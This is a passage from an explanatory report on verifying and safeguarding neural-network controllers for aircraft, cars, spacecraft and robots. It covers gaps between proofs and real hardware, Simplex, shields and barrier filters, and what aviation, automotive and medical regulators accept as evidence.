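Retraining on states from the faulty band could make the network both safe and accurate. But engineers then have to repeat the proof for the whole region, not just for the states they meant to fix. Training on sets of states, as in the navigation task, can greatly reduce the computation each new proof needs.

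If the verifier has listed every region where the network fails, engineers can use a fallback controller in those regions instead of retraining the network. Teuber and colleagues suggest using their lists for either purpose. The fallback also has to stay within the envelope, and for the six failed collision-avoidance networks it would have to cover about 114,000 regions in total.

Changing the network cannot fix some failures. If no advice can prevent a collision, the designers have to increase the detection range or narrow the operating domain. Narrowing the domain can also make a proof possible when the tools can neither prove nor disprove safety on the original one. JuliaReach proved the docking controller safe after the range of starting speeds along each axis was halved, but that proof is useful only if something prevents the spacecraft from starting faster.

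## What can be done where a proof does not cover the real system?

A closed-loop proof covers a model of the plant, a controller that receives the exact state, and a network small enough to verify. Real machines often violate at least one of these conditions. The model may be wrong, the controller may work from camera or lidar data, or the network may be too large to verify. Engineers can extend the proof to cover some of these differences, and they can add a safeguard that overrides the network during operation.

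### Ten verified controllers on a real car

*Case Study: Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) compared proofs with hardware tests on a small racing car that drives through hallways at up to about 2.4 metres per second. The car steers by lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest surface in many directions. The researchers trained twelve networks by trial and error in simulation, each using 21 of the scanner's 1,081 rays. For ten of the twelve networks, a verifier proved that the car would never come within 0.3 metres of a wall during a seven-second run that includes a turn.

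Each network then drove the real car ten times in a hallway with most of the reflective surfaces covered, and ten times with them uncovered. A real run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall, which is easier than staying 0.3 metres away from the walls. DDPG and TD3 are the two training algorithms.

| Networks | Safe runs, reflective surfaces covered | Safe runs, ordinary hallway |
| --- | --- | --- |
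| 6 trained with TD3, all verified | 55 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| 4 trained with DDPG, verified | 35 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| 2 trained with DDPG, not verified | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

One of the verified networks crashed in all ten runs in the ordinary hallway. The two unverified networks did about as well as the verified DDPG networks in both settings, so verification did not predict which of these would crash.

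Ivanov and colleagues attribute the crashes to the lidar rather than to the equations for the car's motion. When a shiny surface deflects a ray, the scanner registers open space where there is a wall. When they removed five rays near the corner in simulation, the network that had crashed ten times out of ten was safe in only 24% of runs. The proofs were correct, but they assumed a scanner that always measures the right distance. The researchers could not train a network to cope with the missing rays using the algorithms they tried.

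*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a similar gap for a robot arm designed to grasp space debris. Some requirements that seemed to hold in simulation conflicted with the limits of the physical hardware.

### Allowing for errors in the plant model

The usual remedy for an inaccurate plant model is to prove safety for a set of disturbances large enough to include the model's errors. In the one-number plant, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), suppose the true growth factor is a instead of 1.2. The model's prediction is then wrong by (a − 1.2)x, which is at most |a − 1.2| in the safe region. The expert u = −0.7x tolerates any disturbance up to 0.5, so its proof already covers every a from 0.7 to 1.7.

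This is more cautious than necessary. With the expert in control, the next state is (a − 0.7)x, which stays in the safe region for any a from −0.3 to 1.7. The disturbance set rules out the lower part of that range because it treats the model error as if it could push the state in either direction at any moment.

Engineers can also use measurements to narrow down the model. Suppose the plant has the form x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t) + w(t), where w is at most 0.05 in magnitude, but they don't know a or b. They start the plant at 0.5 with no control, and the next state is 0.6, so a must lie between 1.1 and 1.3. They then start it at 0 with u = 0.5, and the next state is 0.5, so b must lie between 0.9 and 1.1. Under the expert, the state is multiplied by a − 0.7b at each step, and this factor lies between 0.33 and 0.67 for every combination that fits the data. With the disturbance added, a state in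 the safe region never moves beyond 0.72.

*Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) writes a nonlinear plant's equations as a weighted sum of known functions and derives stability conditions that must hold for every set of weights consistent with the data. The list of functions may include unnecessary ones, but the guarantee fails if the list omits one that the plant's equations need. *Model-Free Verification for Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) derives a proof from measurements without first estimating the equations, but it assumes a linear plant and measurements without noise.

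Both the disturbance limit and the form of the equations are claims about the real machine. Experiments can contradict them but cannot prove them.

### Which images count as possible inputs?

A controller that works from images needs a different kind of model. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies an aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second. A network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing. A simple formula turns the two estimates into a steering angle.

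Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) note in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* that the camera images were originally 200 × 360 pixels in colour, or 216,000 numbers. The controller receives a grey version of 8 × 16 pixels, or 128 numbers. Most combinations of 128 grey values look nothing like a runway, and those that resemble one include views from every possible position. A verifier that treated all these combinations as possible inputs at once could not show that the aircraft steers left when it is too far right.

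Katz and colleagues therefore modelled which images the camera can produce at each position:

1. They took 10,000 images from a flight simulator, each with a known position and heading.
2. They trained a second network, called a generator, to turn a position, a heading and two extra numbers into an image. The extra numbers account for variation between images taken at the same position and heading, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible.
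3. They connected the generator to the controller. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128.
4. They divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells and used a verifier to find the range of steering angles possible in each.
5. From these ranges they worked out which cells the aircraft could enter next, and repeated the calculation over time.

The proof shows that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts there with a reasonably small heading error, and that it settles near the centreline within 16 seconds. The calculation was inconclusive when the aircraft started near the runway's edge and pointed outwards.

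The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. All the training images came from one 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway. To check the generator, Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image was from the closest image it could produce. The check showed that another generator they had tried could draw only the gaps between the centreline dashes. A proof based on that generator would have left out much of what the camera records. But the check only compares generators, and the proof does not account for the remaining distance between training images and generated ones.

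In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) make the extra numbers represent physical conditions, such as lighting, so a proof for a range of these numbers covers a range of conditions that an engineer can name. Their main example is a car that must brake for an obstacle based on 32 × 32 pixel images. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells.

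| Image model | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier grey generator, verified by Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| The same generator, verified by Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New colour model, verified by Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Nearly all the undecided cells in the last row are ones the software had not yet reached. The complete result is for the grey generator, the less realistic image model. It scored 0.449 for structural similarity to images held back from training, where 1 is a perfect match, while the new colour model scored 0.823. The held-back images themselves came from a simulator, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their image model to a real camera.

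Another way to deal with perception is to leave out the images and put a limit on the error in the network's estimate of the state. If the expert in the one-number plant acts on x + e instead of x, the next state is 0.5x − 0.7e, so any error up to 0.71 is safe. The proof is then as easy as before, but the limit on e is hard to establish, because testing gives only the largest error among the images tried. In the racing car, for example, one reflection can make a wall one metre away read as five metres.

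### When the network is too large

For the racing car, the verifier could handle about 40 lidar rays, a small fraction of a full scan. The network took up only 5–20% of the computing time, and most of the rest went to modeling the car and the lidar. Larger networks still took longer to verify. The verifier splits the range of starting positions into small pieces. For the TD3 networks with 21 rays, it averaged 1.3 to 2.4 hours per piece with 64 units in each layer, and 3.8 to 6.4 hours with 128. With 41 rays, it finished 98 of 100 pieces for a network with 64 units per layer and did not finish for one with 128.

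A developer who insists on a proof may have to accept a less accurate network. In the braking example, the image network that came with the original benchmark has 1.73 million parameters and estimates distance with a mean error of 0.17 metres. A smaller network of a simpler type has 98,000 parameters and an error of 0.38 metres. In about 10 GPU-hours, Akinwande and colleagues proved 120 cells safe with the small network and 10 with the large one.

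A runtime safeguard avoids this choice because its proof does not involve the network. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes one that saved a student pilot's life in May 2016. The pilot passed out in a tight turn, and the F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The safeguard, which predicts collisions with the ground, then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The same arrangement works whether the commands come from a person or a neural network.

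### The Simplex architecture

Simplex, which Sha described in 2001, combines the network with a simpler backup controller that engineers have proved safe, and a monitor that chooses between them. In the one-number plant, the expert can serve as the backup. Each step goes as follows:

1. The network proposes an action π(x).
2. The monitor uses the plant model to predict the next state, 1.2x + π(x).
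3. If the prediction is between −1 and 1, the plant receives the network's action. Otherwise, it receives the expert's.

The contrived network outputs zero for x between 0.90 and 0.91. At x = 0.905, the monitor predicts a next state of 1.086, so the expert takes over with u = −0.634, and the actual next state is 0.453.

The proof shows that any action the monitor accepts leads to a state between −1 and 1, and that the backup expert is safe from every such state. It does not depend on the network's weights, so it still holds after retraining and is no harder for a network with a billion parameters. The network's accuracy now determines how often the backup takes over. With starting states spread evenly over the safe region, the monitor intervenes in one run in 200.

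In the original design, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over, which can be an excessive response to one bad action. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) add a rule for handing control back to the network and retrain the network while the system is in use. They tested the method on a simulated rover among obstacles and on a neural controller for an artificial pancreas.

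### Shields for discrete actions

If the controller chooses from a short list of actions, a safeguard can cross out the dangerous ones and leave the choice among the rest to the network. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced this method, called shielding, for learning systems in 2018. Engineers can compute a shield for a plant with a finite number of states as follows:

1. Mark all the unsafe states.
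2. Mark any other state from which every action could lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds no more marks.
4. In each unmarked state, forbid the actions that could lead to a marked one.

Every unmarked state has at least one permitted action, because a state with none would be marked. Suppose the one-number plant accepts only the actions −0.6, −0.3, 0, 0.3 and 0.6. At x = 0.905, the shield permits −0.6 and −0.3, which lead to 0.486 and 0.786, and forbids the other three. If the network ranks the actions, as the ACAS Xu networks do, the system can take the highest-ranked permitted action.

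The amount of computation depends on the number of states in the plant model, not on the size of the network. But a model with many state variables has too many states to mark one by one.

### Filters that change the action as little as possible

For continuous actions, a safety filter looks for the safe action closest to the one the network proposed. Many filters enforce the condition on a barrier function h from the previous section. If the plant moves according to dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, the filter solves this problem at every step:

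minimise ½‖u − π(x)‖² over u, subject to ∇h(x)·[f(x) + g(x)u] + αh(x) ≥ 0

The constraint is that same condition, dh/dt ≥ −αh, with dh/dt written out for this plant. It is linear in u, so solvers can find the answer in real time on a robot.

In the one-number plant, let h(x) = 1 − |x|, the distance to the edge of the safe region, and allow that distance to shrink by at most half in each step. The filter's problem becomes

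minimise (u − π(x))² over u, subject to h(1.2x + u) ≥ ½h(x)

At x = 0.905 the distance to the edge is 0.095, so the next state may be at most 0.9525. Without control, the next state would be 1.086. The smallest sufficient correction is u = 0.9525 − 1.086 = −0.1335.

| Safeguard at x = 0.905 | Action | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 1.086 |
| Simplex, with the expert as backup | −0.634 | 0.453 |
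| Barrier filter | −0.134 | 0.953 |

From 0.953 the network outputs the correct action again, and the filter does not change it. The filter interfered less than the backup but left the plant much closer to the edge.

The smallest correction now can lead to larger ones later. Suppose a network always outputs zero and the filter requires only that the next state stay between −1 and 1. From 0.5, the state grows to 0.864 in three steps without any correction. The filter then has to push it back to 1 and apply −0.2 at every later step to hold it there. A single early correction of −0.6 would have brought the state to zero, where the network's output of zero would keep it. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) proposes a filter that accounts for an estimate of future corrections while keeping the original safety constraint in full.

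### Limited actuators and predictive filters

The filters so far could apply any action they needed, but real motors and control surfaces have limits. If the action in the one-number plant can't exceed 0.15 in either direction, the controller can't keep a state of 0.8 safe. Even with the maximum correction, the state moves to 0.81, then 0.822, and leaves the safe region on the ninth step. The controller can keep the state safe forever only if it starts between −0.75 and 0.75.

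A filter that checks only whether the next state is within the limit of 1 would miss this. At x = 0.7, if the network outputs zero, the next state is 0.84, which is within the limit, but no sequence of allowed inputs can keep the state there. A predictive safety filter searches for a whole plan. The first action must be as close as possible to the network's, every later state must respect the limits, and the plan must end in a terminal set, as in model predictive control. If the filter finds no new plan at a later step, it keeps following the last plan it found.

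If the terminal set is the states from −0.5 to 0.5, a filter that plans 11 steps ahead changes the network's action at x = 0.7 from 0 to −0.13. No six-step plan from 0.7 reaches the terminal set, so a filter with that horizon would have had to act earlier. A longer horizon restricts the network less but takes more computation.

### What still has to be proved

The monitor must act while it can still prevent the failure. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not broken any rule yet but which no braking system can stop in time. ACAS Xu had the same problem. One slow aircraft turned as soon as the intruder came into range and still could not get away, so a safeguard with the same detection range would not have saved it.

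The backup must work from every state in which the monitor may switch to it. Where no proof of this is available, the system can check the backup's plan while it is running. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that such checks are enough to keep a system safe even if the backup is an unverified network. In their simulations, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks did not collide, although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

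The safeguard also needs reliable measurements. If the barrier filter's reading of 0.905 could be wrong by 0.05, the true state might be 0.955, and the filter must apply −0.169 instead of −0.134 to be sure of staying safe. This adjustment works for small errors with a known limit. A reflection that hides a wall from the racing car's network would also hide it from a safeguard that uses the same lidar, so a safeguard is more useful with its own sensor.

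Predictions about the backup rely on a plant model, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantees become invalid if the real system differs significantly from the model. The safeguard must also be switched on, and *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) examines a test aircraft on which the safety pilot and the engineer can turn it off or change its settings. The design includes a signal that indicates when a fault has left the safeguard unable to protect the aircraft.

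These conditions are still easier to check than a large network. A safeguard can also enforce the limits that another proof depends on. The proof for the spacecraft docking controller held only for lower starting speeds, and a safeguard that limits speed could keep the craft within that range. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) applied a safeguard with position and speed limits to neural controllers for spacecraft inspection, and demonstrated it on drones.

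### A flight test

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a barrier-based safeguard on a modified F-16. The safeguard has a backup manoeuvre that returns the aircraft to a normal condition such as level flight. The software repeatedly simulates starting this manoeuvre from the current state. It classifies that state as safe if the simulated aircraft stays within all its limits and ends in a small set of states where the backup is known to be safe indefinitely. As the aircraft gets closer to the edge of the safe states, the software mixes more of the backup's command into the pilot's.

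In 14 tests over five flights, the safeguard kept the aircraft within set limits on acceleration, altitude and horizontal position every time, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. If the tests had been a random sample of flights, 14 successes would show with 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below about 19%. The tests are mainly useful as a check on the model behind the proof. The safeguard was supervising a human pilot, so the tests don't show how a learned controller would perform when the safeguard keeps changing its commands.

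### Filters for large robot policies

Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, are probably the controllers that most need a safeguard. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) lists earlier work that puts barrier filters around such models to avoid collisions or enforce rules that depend on what an object is.

A filter can keep the robot safe and still make it fail at its task. When the filter steers the arm around an obstacle, the arm ends up in positions that no demonstration covered, and the network's next actions become unreliable. This is the distribution shift of behaviour cloning, caused here by the filter. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce it by having operators demonstrate the task along different paths, for example curving to the left or right, while keeping the number of demonstrations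 the same. On a real robot arm with obstacles in its way, the share of runs that were both safe and successful rose from 0% for the ordinary policies to as much as 90%.

The filter represents the robot and the obstacles as ellipsoids, and it finds the obstacles with a camera and a vision-language model. The mathematical guarantee therefore holds only if that model detects the obstacles and locates them correctly.

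Some hazards, such as a spill, are hard to describe with ellipsoids, so researchers have begun to train barrier functions on camera images. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) compares a learned barrier filter with filters that do nothing until the last moment and then switch to a safe policy. A real robot arm completed its task safely 80% of the time with the barrier filter, compared with 38% with a switching filter.

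*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) presents filters that let the user state the safety rule in words. The filters reduced collisions compared with the unfiltered policy, but many collisions remained with the filters that relied on camera images.

| Type of rule | Intervention rate | Result with camera-based filters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid collisions, first task | 18–19% | Collisions in 46–56% of trials |
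| Avoid collisions, second task | 13–18% | Collisions in 58–72% of trials |
| Do steps in the right order, first task | 32–40% | Right order in 74–80%, task completed in 34–52% |
| Do steps in the right order, second task | 69–72% | Right order in 50–64%, task completed in 0–2% |

Each range covers two filters, one trained for a single rule and one trained for all the rules. On the last task, the filter intervened about 70% of the time and the robot almost never finished, though the task may also be hard without a filter. The same filters did better when given the obstacles' exact positions, which suggests that perception is a large part of the problem. A learned barrier is itself a neural network that takes camera images as input, so it needs the same kind of evidence as the policy it supervises.

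## What evidence do regulators and safety standards ask for?

A proof, a test record or a runtime safeguard helps to certify a product only if the authority accepts it as evidence. Civil aviation has the most detailed rules for such evidence, and they base their requirements on the harm a failure could do. For airliners, the authorities' guidance sets limits of 10⁻⁹ per hour for catastrophic failures, 10⁻⁷ for hazardous failures and 10⁻⁵ for major ones.

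These limits apply to whole aircraft functions. Engineers can calculate failure rates for parts that wear out or break, but software does neither, and testing cannot measure such low rates. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, therefore assigns each program a level instead of a maximum failure rate. The levels range from A, if a failure could be catastrophic, to E, if it would have no effect on safety, and higher levels require more checks on how developers wrote and tested the program.

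Levy and Perl cite aviation as a field with measurable safety limits, and say that no major framework for regulating AI has such limits. They add that no recorded airliner crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under this standard. That record excludes crashes in which the software met its specification but the specification was dangerous. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software was working as designed when it pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor.

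### Why networks fit DO-178C poorly

Under DO-178C, developers break each system requirement down into more detailed ones, link those to lines of code, and test the code against them. Suppose a programmer writes the contrived controller for the one-number plant as ordinary code: if x is between 0.90 and 0.91, output zero; otherwise, output −0.7x. Two of the standard's checks would expose the fault:

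- Traceability: a reviewer asks which requirement the first rule implements, and there isn't one.
- Structural coverage: the tests must run every statement at level C and take both outcomes of every decision at level B. Level A adds that each condition in a decision must be shown to affect the result. Any of these forces a test between 0.90 and 0.91.

Suppose a neural network behaves the same way. Its code is a short loop that multiplies, adds and applies the ReLU function. A test at x = 0.5 runs every statement and will usually turn some units on and leave others off, so it also covers both outcomes of the ReLU. The weights cause the faulty band, but the coverage tool treats them as data. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) confirms that one test case can give a network 100% coverage. Slides by the avionics maker Collins Aerospace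 (2023) add that neither the weights nor the lines of code represent design choices that developers can trace to a specific requirement.

Lookup tables and neural networks both store their behaviour as data. An engineer can check each table entry against the calculation that produced it, but can't check a network weight by weight because no single weight has a correct value.

DO-333, the formal-methods supplement published in 2011, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with proofs. The method must be sound. Developers must justify its assumptions and still run tests on the target hardware. Where proofs replace tests, they must also show that they have fully proved every requirement and that the requirements are complete.

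A verifier could prove or refute the requirement that the network's action always keeps the next state between −1 and 1, and it would find the faulty band. It is harder to show that a set of requirements is complete. One property proved for ACAS Xu requires only that the network advise some turn when an intruder is directly ahead, so a turn in the wrong direction also satisfies it. A uniform bound on the difference between the network's actions and the expert's covers every state, but it doesn't rule out the expert's own errors.

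### European guidance and rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published detailed guidance on machine learning but had no binding rules for it by October 2026. It released the second issue of its concept paper in March 2024 and says it already applies its concept papers to individual certification projects through special conditions. EASA (2026) opened a draft third issue for comment until 12 August, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present.

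The binding rules are at an earlier stage. EASA's first proposal, NPA 2025-07, is dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not published its responses in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA plans a second proposal that would adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

The guidance rests on "learning assurance", which means systematic work to find and correct errors in the training process. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers must show that their data are accurate, complete and representative of the operating domain. Developers choose performance metrics and test the network on independent data, including noisy inputs and abnormal conditions. They must also show that converting the trained network into the version on the aircraft does not degrade it.

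One objective requires a quantified generalisation bound, which limits how much worse the network can do on new data than on its training data. A standard bound allows for every network that training could have produced. If there are N of these, the error rate on new data exceeds the rate on n independent training samples by at most

√[(ln N + ln(1/α))/(2n)]

with confidence 1 − α. A small ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters. If each takes up 32 bits, N is 2⁴¹⁶⁰⁰⁰, and even a million training samples give a margin of 38 percentage points at 99% confidence. A million held-out samples give a margin of 0.15 points, because training did not depend on them and N is effectively 1. Both bounds apply to the average error over one distribution, so neither rules out a narrow band in which the network always fails.

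EASA initially accepts only networks trained offline by supervised learning, and only in items below levels A and B. It does not relax the required rigour for a small network inside a larger system.

### The joint standard and the FAA's roadmap

In 2019, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI. It first produced SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which analyzes why existing standards are insufficient. Its process standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, was apparently still a draft in early October 2026. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a slide deck on the seventh draft, gave a target date of June 2026 and reported about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page has listed a target of 31 December 2026.

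The first edition is limited to level C and below, and to networks trained by supervised learning that do not change in service. A second edition is to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning. The committee's slides describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". That is reasonable only if the thresholds come from an analysis of what each error could cause. The draft requires a hazard analysis, and developers can't use the standard if that analysis puts the function above level C.

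The FAA released its roadmap for AI safety assurance in August 2024, according to slides by the FAA (2024). The roadmap sets out principles and leaves detailed requirements to individual projects. It distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in use, and starts with the fixed ones. In meetings with industry, the FAA has also described six characteristics for which it expects developers to set requirements and supply evidence:

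- precision, or how closely the outputs match those in the data;
- behaviour inside and outside the operating domain;
- expected error on new inputs;
- level of confidence in the output;
- sensitivity to changes in the input;
- completeness of the data over all valid inputs.

Precision, sensitivity and completeness correspond to the three parts of the error bound derived from samples: the largest sampled error, the steepness and the distance to the nearest sample. A developer who established all three for every valid input could calculate a uniform error bound. Averages for precision and sensitivity would not be enough to calculate one.

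Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA objects to the draft joint standard because the draft focuses more on the development process than on the finished network. EASA mainly worries about whether the standard will be ready in time for EASA's own rules.

The standards body ASTM International takes a different approach in F3269, a practice for runtime assurance that it published in 2017 and revised in 2021. F3269 covers Simplex-style safeguards, in which the safety argument depends on the monitor and the backup, so the network can be one nobody knows how to certify.

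| Evidence | EASA guidance | Draft joint standard | FAA roadmap and meetings | ASTM F3269 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data coverage | Complete and representative of the operating domain | Criteria for quality, collection and preparation | All valid inputs | None for the network |
| Unseen data | Independent tests and a generalisation bound | Separate test set | Expected error and confidence | None for the network |
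| Robustness | Noise, small changes, abnormal conditions | Set through requirements | Sensitivity to input changes | Monitor limits the effects |
| Formal methods | Under study as an accepted method | Not in the public outline | Not among the six characteristics | Optional |
| Monitoring | Recording and checks in service | Raised in the earlier analysis | Not among the six characteristics | Central requirement |
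| Numerical accuracy threshold | None; developer sets targets | None; follows from system requirements | None; developer sets requirements | None |

### A network taken through the FAA's process

In its first application to the FAA, Collins Aerospace proposed a small network for a modest function, suggesting an efficient cruising altitude to the pilot. The network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins described the network and its operating domain, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper, which records the evidence it will accept for this network. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, do not report that the FAA has approved equipment containing the network.

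The function is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion. DO-178C does not require structural coverage or tracing to source code at that level, so the project avoided the two checks that suit networks least. It is a useful precedent for advisory tools but not much of one for a network that steers.

CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* cites a manager at EASA, the European aviation regulator, as saying that the agency might, in early 2026, certify an AI system that detects other aircraft. EASA's summary of its work, written for a September 2026 conference, lists guidance, rule proposals and research, but no approved product. There appears to be no public example of a neural network certified to control the flight path of a civil aircraft.

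### Road vehicles

In the United States, carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. The main engineering standards for a learned driving function are voluntary, and each covers a different part of the problem.

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. It grades them from A to D by severity, exposure and how easily the driver can stay in control. For grade D, the highest, it gives a target of 10⁻⁸ random hardware failures per hour, but it gives no such target for software. The methods it recommends for the higher grades include formal verification.

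ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a network misjudging a bend. Under this standard, developers search for conditions that make the function unsafe, reduce the risk from those they find, and argue that the remaining unknown ones are rare enough. They have to set and justify their own acceptance criteria. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on training data, robustness, safety arguments and monitoring for AI in vehicles.

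UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a complete safety argument for an autonomous vehicle, an independent assessment, and measurements in service that show whether the argument still holds. None of the four documents sets a minimum accuracy for a driving network.

### Automated insulin dosing

An automated insulin system reads a glucose sensor and adjusts a pump. US regulations set accuracy limits for sensors approved to work with such systems. For readings between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre, the manufacturer must show with 95% confidence that more than 70% are within 15% of a reference blood measurement and more than 99% are within 40%. Also, when the sensor reads above 180, no matching blood measurement may be below 70, because the controller would give insulin to someone whose glucose was already too low.

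The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a separate category for the controller in 2019 and set no equivalent accuracy score for it. The manufacturer must supply clinical data from the intended users, test whether people can use the device safely, and show how it handles lost or faulty communication with the sensor and pump. A sensor reading can be compared with a true value, but several insulin doses may be acceptable at the same moment, and the important result is how the patient's glucose responds.

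In 2024, University of Virginia researchers published a small trial of a neural network that imitates a predictive insulin controller. Given the same inputs, the network's recommendations differed from the original's by about 0.03 units of insulin an hour on average. Fifteen people used each controller for 20 hours, and their glucose was in the target range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original. No serious adverse events occurred, but by the rule of three, 300 hours with the network and no such event only rule out rates above about one per 100 hours at 95% confidence. The trial tested feasibility and did not lead directly to approval.

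### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used in the instructions for use. The article also covers resilience to errors and faults, and suggests backup systems as one way to achieve it. It requires the European Commission to encourage better benchmarks, but it sets no numerical threshold and doesn't require formal proof. A company could state that its network agrees with an expert in 98% of cases, but the article doesn't specify whether 98% is appropriate.

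The article's duties do not apply yet. Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation* explains that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, although most other provisions began to apply on 2 August. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, 2 August 2028. EASA's 2025 proposal is meant to introduce the requirements for aircraft through aviation law.

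### Where an accuracy figure belongs in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller ones, and supports each with evidence. Engineers often draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that also shows the argument's assumptions. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a safety case for an underwater vehicle that inspects pipes, with evidence from network verification, simulation and runtime monitoring.

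For the one-number plant, suppose the main claim is that the state always stays between −1 and 1 when gusts push it by up to 0.3 a step. The expert then tolerates an imitation error of up to 0.2. The argument could be as follows:

| Claim | Evidence | Role of an accuracy figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The stated limits and starting states cover the intended use | Hazard analysis | None |
| The expert is safe if its action is wrong by at most 0.2 | Proof: 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1 | None |
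| The network is always within 0.2 of the expert | Largest error of 0.1 at 20 evenly spaced states, and a combined steepness of at most 2 | Supplies the 0.1 |
| The growth factor is 1.2 and gusts never exceed 0.3 | Measurements on the real plant | None |
| The installed program matches the network in the proof | Hardware tests and a bound on rounding | Compares the two versions |
| Conditions in service stay within the limits | Monitoring and control of changes | May reveal a change over time |

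This argument uses the largest error at the samples, which is useful only with the limit on steepness. It does not use the mean error. In practice, the error bound must be slightly below 0.2 to leave room for rounding. If a runtime safeguard guarantees safety instead, the agreement rate helps predict how often the backup will take over, which affects how useful the system is.

A safety case can also look complete and still be wrong. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe. Independent reviewers therefore need to look for evidence against each claim.

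### Should the standards require more proof?

The FAA's objection to the joint standard points to a weakness in any process-based approach. A developer could document the data, freeze the network and pass every test on independent data, and still deliver a network that fails on a narrow band of inputs. The simulated airship controller that Teuber and colleagues tested performed very well on average, but their verifier proved it unsafe in large parts of its input space. Levy and Perl make a related complaint that AI law requires developers to control risk without stating how much risk is acceptable.

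The usual reply is that proofs are unavailable for many useful systems. Levy and Perl favour statistical limits partly because they consider exact verification impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. Verifiers have solved some open-loop problems on far larger image networks, but those problems concerned small changes to individual photographs, and the closed-loop benchmarks of 2026 used much smaller networks. Nobody can write a formula for which images contain a pedestrian, so a rule that required a full proof would bar pedestrian detectors from use however many accidents they prevented.

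Manufacturers also object to special treatment for AI. The AIA, a US aerospace industry association, says machine learning should not have to meet stricter safety requirements than conventional systems with the same risk. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, a Collins representative argues for checking what a feature does and how it affects safety, regardless of the technology it uses.

Equal treatment still requires a replacement for the traceability and coverage checks, which are of little use for a network. For controllers as small as the ACAS Xu networks, a proof is a reasonable replacement. Regulators could require developers to prove the properties that current tools can handle and to justify leaving any others unproved. For larger networks, regulators can restrict the system to less critical tasks or require a verified safeguard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the joint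 committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, which cover the functions where a wrong action could do the most harm.
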